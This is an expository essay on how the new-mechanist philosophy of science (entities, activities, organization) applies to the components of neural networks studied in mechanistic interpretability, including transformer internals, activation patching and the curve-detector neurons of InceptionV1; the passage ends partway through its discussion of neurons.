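# Entities, activities and organization in neural network mechanisms

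## How a transformer computes, and the question about its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by finding the mechanisms inside it. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers of science known as the new mechanists has tried to define what a mechanism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes the minimal definition as broadly adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for it. In the greenhouse effect, for example, the Earth and its atmosphere are entities, and radiating and trapping heat are activities.

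A neural network is harder to divide into entities and activities, because everything in it is a number or an operation on numbers. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and researchers say they have found the mechanism. Which items in the network are entities, and which are activities? Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. They also point out that the obvious structural pieces of a network often don't match any clear function. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, complain that researchers often discuss mechanisms without defining the basic causal units in them. This gap matters in practice because people use mechanistic explanations to decide where to intervene.

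Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Classifying its parts has to start from what it computes.

### One forward pass

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers that it computes from a particular input. (An activation is a number, and the word's likeness to the philosophers' "activity" settles nothing.)

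A forward pass is one run from input text to output scores. It begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we treat each of the four words in "The Colosseum is in" as one token. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary, so the run starts with four vectors, one at each position. From here on, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, this vector contains anywhere from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

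The stream then goes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and it changes the stream only by adding to it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer number, counting from zero, and $x_\ell$ is the residual stream entering that layer. The term $a_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP, and $x_{\ell+1}$ is the stream that the next layer receives. In the standard design, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full, the MLP works on the stream after the attention output has been added, so $m_\ell$ depends on $x_\ell + a_\ell$. Some transformers run attention and the MLP in parallel instead.

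Applying the update $L$ times, once for each of $L$ layers, gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. The last vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added along the way. This makes it tempting to treat each term as a separate contribution, and much interpretability work does. But the terms are not independent of one another: every layer computes its output from the running total, so a change to an early term usually changes the later ones too. The equation also omits layer normalization, a rescaling of the stream before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues leave it out because, up to a variable scaling factor, they can fold it into the neighbouring weights.

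Researchers say that heads and MLPs "read from" and "write to" the stream. Reading means multiplying the stream by a matrix of weights, and writing means adding a result back to it.

An attention head is a unit that copies transformed information from some token positions to others. For the output at position $i$, it does the following:

1. It computes a value vector at each position $j$ that it can draw on, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
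2. It mixes these vectors in proportions $A_{ij}$, which gives $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
3. It multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

The proportions $A_{ij}$ make up the head's attention pattern. To obtain them, the head computes a query vector $W_Q x_i$ and a key vector $W_K x_j$, takes their dot product, divides it by the square root of the head's dimension, and turns the resulting scores into positive proportions that sum to one. These proportions are activations, because the head computes them afresh for each input, though people often call them "attention weights". In GPT-style models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

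In the Colosseum example, the network predicts the next word from the vector at "in". Any information it has computed about the landmark must reach that position through attention heads, because no other component moves information between positions.

The number of units in an attention layer depends partly on how one writes the arithmetic. The original description of the transformer stacks all the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the output is exactly the same as if each head had run alone and added its own result. They prefer the second description for understanding a network, but grant that the first is more efficient to compute.

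The MLP applies the same function at every position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the stream into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately; in the original transformer it replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ brings the result back to the length of the stream. The biases, $b_1$ and $b_2$, are also learned.

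After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned the locations of landmarks, "Rome" gets a high score. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which amounts to the product $W_U W_E$. Its output depends only on the current token, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

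### Neurons, directions and circuits

In the narrow sense, neurons are the entries of the MLP's longer vector after $\sigma$ has acted on them. Mueller and colleagues use the word more widely, for any single entry of an activation vector, including the output of a whole layer. Even in the narrow sense, "this neuron" can mean a slot in the vector, the number in that slot on one prompt, or the weights that produce the number. The MLP runs at every position, so one neuron has four values on a four-token prompt.

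The word "layer" is also used loosely. In the update equation, a layer is a stage of computation with its own weights. But Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers single out a full layer as a cause of some behaviour, they typically mean its output vector.

Many of the units that researchers study are not specified by the architecture. An activation vector with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property of the input appears to be encoded. The dot product $v^\top a$ measures how far an activation $a$ lies along a direction $v$ of unit length. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one of the axes. Researchers can go through the neurons one by one, but they have no list of the other directions and have to train an additional tool on top of the network, such as a classifier, to find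 them.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network said to carry out a particular task. Barez and colleagues let its nodes be either computational units, such as heads and MLPs, or items that represent something; its edges stand for the flow of information. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a small circuit as a teaching example, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture of the two embeddings by raising the score of "Prize".

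That description separates nouns from verbs, as in "a head copies" or "a neuron responds", but a causal graph does not preserve the difference. Mueller and colleagues allow the graph's nodes to be inputs, actions, computations or transformations, and all of them are drawn the same way. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organization of activations, of representational units, or of the transformations applied to them, which leaves open whether the organized items are entities or activities. So readers cannot answer the philosophers' question from a published circuit diagram, even an accurate one.

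### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test which units matter to a behaviour by interfering with a forward pass. To ablate a unit, they overwrite its activations with zeros, or with their average over a dataset, and let the pass continue. If the behaviour breaks, those activations were relevant to it.

In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run of a model with those saved from a run on a different prompt. For example, they might insert an MLP's output on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the inserted output carried information about the landmark, because the prompts differ only in the landmark.

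The direction of a patch affects what the experimenter finds. If the contrasting prompt in the Nobel example is random words, what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising means inserting activations from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run. Noising the head, the neuron or the embeddings stops the model from predicting "Prize", so all of them are necessary. Denoising inserts activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into the random-word run. Denoising the neuron's output is enough to restore "Prize", but denoising the head's output is not, so someone who had only denoised might conclude that the neuron was the whole circuit.

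Ablation can also mislead, because some networks contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head is disrupted and then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, making the ablated head look much less important than it had been.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality and interpretability claims, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to illustrate the limits of what a successful intervention proves. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

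Both techniques are even less able to sort parts into entities and activities, because they overwrite a value that a unit has produced. An experimenter who "ablates a head" leaves its weights unchanged and erases its output for that run, which removes the head's contribution and the effect of its copying together. The experiment can show that the head's output made a difference, but not whether the explanation should name the head or the copying as the component.

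### Four uses of "feature"

The word "feature" causes the most trouble. Many researchers use it for a network's basic unit, but Joshi and colleagues find four uses of it in mechanistic interpretability. In early work, a feature could be an individual neuron. It can also be a direction, and Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. According to Joshi and colleagues, the dominant use now is for an element of a dictionary, which is a large set of directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained on the first one's activations). Researchers want such a large set because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Finally, a feature can be a node in a circuit.

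These uses of "feature" overlap, since a dictionary element is a direction and may also serve as a node, but claims about them are tested differently. Checking a claim about a neuron means looking at one number, whereas a claim about a dictionary element depends on a trained autoencoder and the settings chosen for it. Joshi and colleagues think the ambiguity reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The term also has uses beyond these four. Joshi and colleagues use it for any subspace of a representation, interpretable or not. Barez and colleagues use it for any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally bears on it, which includes curved shapes as well as straight lines.

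Williams and colleagues describe a confusion that affects all of these. Sometimes "feature" means something inside the network, and sometimes it means a property of the input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the phrase that Joshi and colleagues quote for the neuron use describes neurons that "correspond to natural 'features' in the input", so the features are in the input and the neurons are in the network. Only a vehicle, such as a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", can be a component of the network's mechanism.

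### The candidates

Mueller and colleagues' catalogue of the units that researchers have tried includes layers, submodules, neurons, attention heads, subspaces and directions. With the other items from the forward pass, and a few that appear only under further analysis, the list of things to sort is as follows:

- weights, and the matrices that contain them
- activations
- token positions
- neurons
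- attention heads
- attention patterns
- MLPs
- layers
- the residual stream
- matrix multiplications, additions and nonlinear functions
- directions, and subspaces of several dimensions
- dictionary features
- curved shapes in activation space
- weight components, which are matrices that sum to the network's weights
- circuits

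## Philosophical accounts of what a mechanism is made of

Sorting the candidates into entities and activities requires a test for each. Most new mechanists agree that a mechanism has two kinds of component, things and what the things do, but they disagree about how fundamental the difference is. They also use different terms. Kaiser surveys the debate in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* and finds that some authors write of entities and activities, others of parts and interactions, and others of parts and operations.

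### Entities and activities

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, introduced the pair of terms that prevailed, "entities" and "activities". They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The first neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron. The second neuron then depolarizes, meaning its interior becomes less negatively charged.

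The neurons, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. An entity's properties determine which activities it can engage in. The transmitter, for example, binds to the receptor because of their structures and charge distributions. The organization is partly spatial, since the neurons must lie close enough for the transmitter to diffuse across the gap, and partly temporal, since the activities need a certain order, rate and duration.

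Machamer and colleagues also break depolarization itself into steps. A resting neuron has a potential of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. When a wave of depolarization reaches a sodium channel, a protein in the membrane, it repels a positively charged spiral section of the protein. The spiral rotates and opens a pore. Other sections of the protein then bend into the pore and make it selective for sodium, and sodium ions move through it into the cell. At each step, something acts and thereby brings about the next step. Machamer and colleagues call this productive continuity and require it of any complete description. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever someone cannot say what an arrow stands for.

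This requirement has an odd consequence for neural networks. The arithmetic of a forward pass has no gaps, so a printout of every weight and operation might seem to satisfy it. But Machamer and colleagues also want each step to be intelligible in terms that the relevant field accepts, and billions of multiplications are not intelligible to anyone. Every field, they say, "bottoms out" in entities and activities that it treats as unproblematic. In molecular biology and neurobiology they find four types of bottom-level activity:

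- geometrical and mechanical, such as turning and fitting
- electrochemical, such as bonding
- energetic, such as diffusion
- electromagnetic, such as the conduction of nerve impulses

The paper's list of kinds of activity does not include multiplying a vector by a matrix, but the paper predicts that scientists will discover more kinds. It also allows that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once someone writes it in a programming language and runs it on a machine.

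They also avoid calling a mechanism's starting conditions "inputs", because most of these conditions, such as the structure of the sodium channel, are parts of the mechanism and do not enter it from outside. By the same reasoning, a network's weights would belong to the set-up of its mechanism, and only the prompt would be an input.

Machamer and colleagues call their view dualist because they think a mechanism needs both entities and activities, and they defend it against philosophers who would drop one of the two. Some of these philosophers, whom they call substantivalists, accept only entities and properties, including capacities, and reduce an activity to a change of properties. Machamer and colleagues reply that people identify capacities through activities. For example, nobody knows that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches without knowing that it relieves them. They add that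 describing an activity as a series of states leaves out how each state produces the next.

Process ontologists make the opposite reduction, from entities to processes. Machamer and colleagues reply that they know of no activity in neurobiology or molecular biology that is not the activity of some entity. This reply draws on only two sciences, so someone would have to check that it holds for computing before relying on it there.

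### Parts and interactions

In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through parts interacting "according to direct causal laws". A lower-level mechanism would explain each of these laws, unless it was a fundamental law of physics. Machamer and colleagues object that biologists rarely have laws of this kind. For example, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA.

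Glennan later stopped relying on laws. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note in *Explanation* that by 2002 he was writing of "invariant change-relating generalizations" instead. On this view, two parts interact whenever a change in one part's properties alters the other's. Kaiser classes the view as monist because it reduces interactions to entities and their properties.

The 2002 version fits a neural network surprisingly well. Before the nonlinear function acts, the total for neuron $i$ in an MLP is

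$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j + b_i$$

Raising $x_j$ by $\Delta$ therefore raises $z_i$ by $W_{ij}\Delta$, whatever the other entries of $x$ are. Each weight expresses a generalization about how changing one number changes another, and this generalization holds under intervention. If the numbers are properties of parts, this description has parts, properties and interactions but does not mention activities. A dualist could answer that it includes two activities under other names, multiplying and adding, because they turn the change in $x_j$ into the change in $z_i$.

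In *The New Mechanical Philosophy* (2017), Glennan arrived at the minimal mechanism, the broadly adopted definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia. It requires neither laws nor regularity. Glennan now accepts activities and treats interactions as an important class of them. He agrees with Machamer and colleagues that entities and activities cannot exist without each other. But he still rejects dualism, because he thinks things that depend on each other in this way cannot belong to distinct ontological categories.

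### Parts and operations

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its component parts, its component operations and their organization. Their example is the heart. Its chambers contract and relax, and its valves block blood from flowing backwards. The chambers and valves have to be in the right places and act at the right times for the heart to pump.

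Every operation involves at least one part. Typically, an active part starts or maintains the operation, and at least one passive part undergoes a change. When a heart chamber contracts, the chamber is active and the blood is passive because it changes location. The authors prefer the word "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to the parts involved, as when an enzyme operates on another molecule. They leave the metaphysical status of operations to Machamer and colleagues, and Kaiser notes that Bechtel attaches no metaphysical claim to the term.

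They also object to the 2000 definition's description of a mechanism as running from start to finish. They argue that it encourages people to think of a linear process, whereas a biological mechanism responds continuously to the larger mechanism around it. This objection is weak for a single forward pass, which does have a first and last step, but it matters more for recurrent networks, which feed their own states back into themselves.

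Bechtel and Abrahamsen also distinguish a mechanism from an explanation. A mechanism in nature operates whether or not anyone has discovered it, and people explain a phenomenon by building a model of the mechanism responsible for it, often as a diagram. A published circuit is such a model, so it can be wrong about the network. Even an accurate circuit can divide the network up in a way that suits the person drawing it.

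### Dualism against monism

Kaiser breaks the dualist position into three theses:

1. **Irreducibility.** Entities and activities belong to distinct ontological kinds, because activities do not reduce to the properties of entities.
2. **Interdependency.** In a mechanism, entities and activities necessarily exist together and determine each other.
3. **Parity.** Neither kind is more fundamental than the other.

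The dispute is mainly about the first. Glennan's earlier accounts rejected it, and his later one still rejects distinctness. His later work seems to accept parity, but Kaiser doubts that he can do so consistently. If activities reduce to changes in the properties of entities, it is hard to see how activities and entities could be equally fundamental.

One argument that activities are irreducible appeals to scientific practice. In their 2013 defence of activities, Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson point out that scientists describe mechanisms with verbs as well as nouns, and that they study and manipulate activities. Kaiser replies that this is already a philosophical interpretation of what scientists do. A monist could describe the same work as studying objects and how their properties change.

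Another argument is that only activities explain how one change produces another. James Tabery complained that the "bringing about" in Glennan's interactions is a black box. A verb such as "releasing" specifies how the opening of a channel leads to calcium ions moving elsewhere. But critics including Stathis Psillos and James Woodward object that dualists never give a satisfactory analysis of productivity, so such verbs may only rename what needs explaining. Phillip Torres thinks explaining how changes are brought about is a job for scientists in any case. Psillos also objects that the dualists' arguments from how people describe and come to know mechanisms have no bearing on what exists. Kaiser accepts part of this criticism but thinks metaphysicians of science should take scientific practice seriously.

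Illari and Williamson also argue that explaining change through activities is more economical than explaining it through dispositions, such as a receptor's disposition to bind. A disposition belongs to a single entity, whereas an activity can involve any number of entities, so describing one complicated activity would take many dispositions. Kaiser objects that having few general categories with many members may be no worse than having more categories with fewer members.

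Neural networks don't settle this dispute, but they change it, because the architecture specifies the calculation that produces one number from another. A monist can take this as evidence that properties and their dependencies are enough, while a dualist can say that the specified calculation is the activity Tabery wanted. Classifying components doesn't require resolving the dispute, since monists also distinguish between a part and what happens to it.

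### A checklist for the two kinds

Kaiser gives five features of each kind of component, and these features depend on a distinction between continuants and occurrents. A continuant, such as a calcium ion in a muscle fibre, is wholly present at every time it exists, rather than divided into earlier and later parts. An occurrent is an event or process made up of temporal parts. For example, when a molecule of ATP (the cell's energy carrier) binds to a pump, the two parts of the event are the initial collision and the formation of chemical bonds that follows.

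Entities, on her account, have these features:

1. They are material objects, and so continuants.
2. They have properties that allow them to engage in specific activities.
3. As components of a mechanism, they engage in an activity at least once while it runs.
4. They can be involved actively or passively. ATP binds actively to a pump, and the pump is the passive partner.
5. They are relatively stable and robust.

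Activities have these:

1. They extend over time, and so are occurrents.
2. They are actual. The release of calcium can be a component of muscle contraction, but an unexercised ability to release calcium cannot.
3. They produce change, which makes them types of cause.
4. They need at least one actively involved entity. When a gene undergoes transcription, an enzyme has to do the transcribing.
5. They can involve any number of entities, including just one.

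The last feature is controversial, because Tabery and Melinda Fagan think that a productive activity needs at least two entities. Tabery says that when a single protein changes shape, there are still interactions at a lower level. Kaiser replies that interactions among the protein's own parts do not add a second entity alongside the protein. If she is right, a nonlinear function that acts on one neuron's value could be an activity of that neuron alone.

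Read literally, the first requirement, that entities be material objects, excludes almost everything in a neural network. A direction in activation space is not a material object, and an attention head is one only in the sense that some hardware carries out its calculations. Anyone using the checklist therefore has to relax this requirement or apply it to the chips instead. The requirement that entities be continuants is easier to keep. A weight matrix is present throughout a forward pass. An activation may exist only briefly, but that does not make it an occurrent, since even a short-lived thing like a soap bubble is wholly present for as long as it lasts.

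The requirement that entities engage in an activity would also exclude backup heads from the mechanism in an undisturbed run if they contributed nothing to it. These heads take over when researchers disable another head, but in an undisturbed run that ability would be an unexercised disposition.

It is less clear which entity is active when a head multiplies the residual stream by its weights, because the arithmetic treats the matrix and the vector just as two factors. Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that the passive part changes. The multiplication changes the stream but not the weights, which suggests that the head is active and the stream passive. This agrees with how researchers talk. But Bechtel and Abrahamsen leave open whether the active part also changes, so their description supports this reading without proving it.

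### Which items belong to the mechanism

Being an entity or an activity does not make something part of a particular mechanism. The heart pumps blood and also makes a sound, but anything that contributes only to the sound is not part of the pumping mechanism. Kaiser reviews several criteria for deciding which entities and activities belong to a mechanism.

Natural boundaries, such as membranes and skin, do not reliably mark where a mechanism begins and ends. The mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre, and the fibre contains many things that play no part in contraction. In a neural network, the closest equivalents to natural boundaries are the divisions its designers drew between heads and layers. If biology is a guide, there is no reason to expect the mechanism for a behaviour to stop at these divisions.

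Another proposal, from Glennan in 1996, is that a mechanism's parts must have "a kind of robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism". Kaiser treats this robustness as a feature that many entities share and doubts that it can identify components.

One criterion, which goes back to Herbert Simon's work in 1962, identifies a mechanism's components by how strongly they interact. In many systems, the parts of an object interact more strongly and more often with each other than with their surroundings. But the criterion requires choosing a threshold, and interaction strength does not distinguish components from background conditions or from side effects that don't contribute to the phenomenon. A researcher who isolated a circuit by keeping only a network's strongest connections would face both problems.

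The remaining criteria are based on relevance to the phenomenon. Carl Craver's version, mutual manipulability, has two conditions. First, the component must be part of the system. Second, changing the component's activity must change the phenomenon, and changing the phenomenon must change the component's activity. Ablation and activation patching test whether changing the component changes the phenomenon. To test the other direction, a researcher might switch the model to a different task and see whether a component, such as an attention head, behaves differently.

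But changing the task usually means changing the prompt, which also changes the head's input. The head's response could then be an ordinary effect of that input. Critics of Craver raise a similar worry, that his relation between part and whole turns out to be a kind of causation. Kaiser separately objects to the parthood condition. Craver seems to understand parthood as spatial inclusion, which conflicts with the fact that mechanisms cross natural boundaries. It is also not obvious what spatial inclusion would mean for a network.

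Other philosophers adapt John Mackie's analysis of causes. On their view, a component is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a set of components that is sufficient for the phenomenon, although other sets might be sufficient too. The first-layer head in the "Nobel Peace" example fits this description, since it is necessary for the prediction but not sufficient by itself. Backup heads are harder to accommodate, because a head looks partly redundant if the network can lose it and keep most of the behaviour. Kaiser also notes that the criterion does not easily exclude things that merely correlate with a component.

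All the relevance criteria make membership depend on how someone describes the phenomenon. Bechtel concluded in 2015 that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms on nature. Kaiser describes a realist reply, in which scientists choose the phenomenon to study, but once they have specified it precisely, the world determines which components are responsible for it. For neural networks, this means that researchers must describe a behaviour precisely before they can ask which components are responsible for it. "How the model knows geography" is probably too imprecise to determine a set of components, but "why it scores 'Rome' above 'Paris' on these prompts" might be precise enough.

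### What philosophers of AI count as entities

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. The aim is to find a system's functional organization, which they define as "the organised activities of their functionally relevant components". A functionally relevant component can be any unit or structure that serves a specific function, such as a neuron, a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons.

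This definition is deliberately open, which suits a field that keeps finding new units. But it only tests for relevance. Both neurons and operations can serve a function, so it does not separate entities from activities. Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that networks cannot be decomposed into parts with different roles. They answer that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that we can find out how decomposable a given network is only by trying to decompose it.

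Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes entities in general terms as medium-independent vehicles, and activities as the manipulations these vehicles undergo. A medium-independent vehicle is a state that a computation treats only by its differences from other states, whatever it is physically made of. A number passed from one layer to the next would be an example. But when Rabiza describes an image classifier, the entities are neurons, circuits, layers and filters (small grids of weights that slide across an image).

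A filter transforms the numbers that pass through the network rather than being one of them, so it is not a vehicle in the first sense. Kaiser's distinction between active and passive involvement could reconcile the two answers. The filter would be the active entity, the vehicle would be the passive one, and convolution (applying the filter at each place in the image) would be the activity. Without some such addition, the general statement includes manipulations but nothing that performs them.

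Rabiza also addresses the objection that a neural network is not a genuine mechanism. Strict mechanists want an explanation to specify every causally relevant part without placeholders, while a network is usually an abstract specification that computers simulate with matrix operations. Rabiza first replies that a network description is a mechanism sketch, which omits physical details on purpose. The sketch still constrains the hardware, which must be able to distinguish the states that the computation distinguishes.

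The second reply is that computing systems are functional mechanisms, which Rabiza defines by their purposes. It uses Gualtiero Piccinini's example of a Turing machine that nobody has built. The machine's tape and processing device still have functions and an organization, and together they explain what it would compute. This reply relaxes Kaiser's demand for material objects. But if an item counts as an entity only because of its role in a computation, then calling it an entity no longer provides independent evidence that the role is real.

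Other authors treat features as the main entities. Williams and colleagues report that interpretability researchers commonly assume that features are the fundamental components of neural networks. Williams and colleagues separate two senses of "feature", vehicle and content, and only the vehicle can be a component. This leaves open which kind of component the vehicle is, because they describe it as an internal "symbol, signal, or aspect of activity". A symbol sounds like an entity, while an aspect of activity sounds like a property of something that happens.

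Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles because researchers cannot see them directly and have to posit them to explain what they can see. They call features both "unseen entities" and the relevant variables in a model's computation. A variable in an equation can stand for a thing, a property of a thing or the rate of a process. They also don't commit to a particular view of how networks represent features. So when they call features "entities", they express a belief that there is something to discover, without settling what sort of thing it is.

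These papers also differ over whether a network has one correct set of parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the model contains an ideal explanation for researchers to extract, and they argue that it is unique. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption of a single true decomposition and would judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. A realist of the kind Kaiser describes could accept different decompositions for different phenomena. But if two decompositions explain the same behaviour equally well, the realist has to choose between them or show that they are compatible, for example as descriptions at different mechanistic levels.

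### What they count as activities

The AI papers cover activities in less detail. Kästner and Crook give examples of components but no comparable list of what the components do. Their term "epistemic activities" refers to the work of researchers, such as decomposition and localization. They quote a summary of a curve-detecting circuit in which filters "turn into" rudimentary lines, which "build" lines and early curves. These verbs make the circuit easy to follow, but they aren't literal, and a reader still has to find out which calculation each one stands for.

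Rabiza's list for an image classifier includes convolution, pooling (merging the outputs of groups of neurons) and nonlinear functions. Another passage lists activation, backpropagation (calculating how changes to each weight would affect the network's error) and error minimization as activities during training. These are different mechanisms, because one explains how the network classifies an image and the other explains how it became able to. Weights take part in both, but only training changes them.

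In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) follow Machamer and colleagues in starting from organized entities and activities. They first describe circuits as chains of operations that detect input features and transform them into output features. They then define a circuit more formally as a subgraph whose nodes are components such as attention heads or neurons. The operations in the first description are activities, while the nodes in the second are entities. The two descriptions could fit together if each head performed one operation, but that is an empirical claim that does not follow from the definition of a circuit.

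Millière and Buckner also reject naming activities in the easiest way, as matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions. They think describing an entire language model as a sequence of these operations would be correct but useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a specific context. They call the mistake of relying on such descriptions the Re-description Fallacy. In the terms of Machamer and colleagues, matrix multiplication may be where the explanation of a network bottoms out, but an explanation also needs activities above that level. People look for phrases such as "copying a name" and "comparing two numbers", but experiments are needed to determine whether these describe anything in the network beyond the arithmetic.

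For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the activities are computations over representations. They ask that an explanation follow the model's own steps as well as predict the right outputs. Their measure of faithfulness compares the intermediate activations the explanation gives at each layer, $s_i$, with the model's actual activations, $x_i$. An explanation is more faithful when these match more closely across the data.

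This is a stricter test than comparing outputs, but it still compares only states. It would give the same score to two explanations that match on every $s_i$ but differ on how a layer turns one state into the next, for instance on whether three heads act separately or jointly. Machamer and colleagues similarly objected that descriptions consisting only of state changes omit the activities that produce those changes.

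"Mechanism" also has another technical meaning, which is part of the trouble. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name of mechanistic interpretability to causal mechanisms. In a causal model, a mechanism is a function that transforms some variables, the causes, into others, the effects. In the diagram A → B → C, each arrow would be a mechanism by itself, whereas for the new mechanists the mechanism is the whole arrangement, including whatever A, B and C stand for. Saphra and Wiegreffe also find people using "mechanistic" for any study of a model's internals, and even for any work from a particular research community, so a paper can legitimately be called mechanistic without having identified any entities.

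## Neurons: the curve detectors of a vision network

A single neuron is the easiest candidate to classify as an entity. The best-documented neurons are in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. InceptionV1 is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights at every place in the image and has one value per place, much as an MLP neuron in a transformer has one value per token.

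In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer called 3b. They claim that each detects curves of a particular orientation. Nobody trained these neurons to detect curves, so the claim needs evidence.

### How researchers identified the curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. One relies on feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For these neurons, the result is always a curve. Because the program adds only what increases the firing, this shows that curves cause it, but it doesn't show what causes weaker activations.

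To study curve detectors, Cammarata sorted over 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly one such neuron, 3b:379, had responded to them. The images he labelled as curves were mostly the ones that made it fire strongly. But strong firing is rare, and curves and imperfect curves together account for only 55% of the neuron's average output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to misfires and labelling errors, because tracing activations back to the previous layer revealed faint curves he had missed. They may be right, but they are using the neuron's activations to correct the labels that were supposed to test it. Their claim that the neurons have no meaningful secondary function is therefore less secure than their claim that the neurons respond to curves.

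Artificial images allow more control. Simple drawings of curves pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and angles produced stronger responses as the researchers rounded them off. When they rotated photographs that excited one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation began to fire.

The other arguments come from the weights. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in the previous layer to each curve detector in 3b. If the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The 3b detector thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve, each tangent to the larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. In the layer after 3b, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals.

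Finally, the researchers used this algorithm to build replacement neurons, setting all the weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by the same group, compares the replacements with the originals on drawn curves and finds that they behave approximately alike across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the researchers understood how the neurons detect curves, but weaker evidence about secondary functions, because a test that uses only curves cannot reveal responses to anything else.

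These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the curve detectors robust in the sense of being detectable by several independent means. But each method starts by choosing a neuron, so all of them could succeed even if other neurons also helped to represent curves. The ten detectors do leave gaps in the range of orientations, and some neurons that respond to two orientations help to fill them.

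### Scoring a curve detector

A curve detector fits Kaiser's checklist well once we relax the requirement that entities be material objects. It is a continuant because its weights persist. The architecture gives it a definite boundary, with its own incoming weights and output. Its weights are properties that enable it to respond to curves. It is passive when earlier neurons drive it and active when it excites or inhibits later ones.

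The curve detector also seems robust. Kaiser's example of a robust entity is the ATPases, proteins that occur in many different mechanisms and keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other vision networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, though they call this evidence anecdotal. The neuron's response is less stable than its weights, since barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can shift its activation by several standard deviations.

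Firing in response to a curve qualifies as an activity because it has stages, actually occurs, and changes what later neurons compute. The neuron first sums its weighted inputs, then applies a nonlinear function to the sum.

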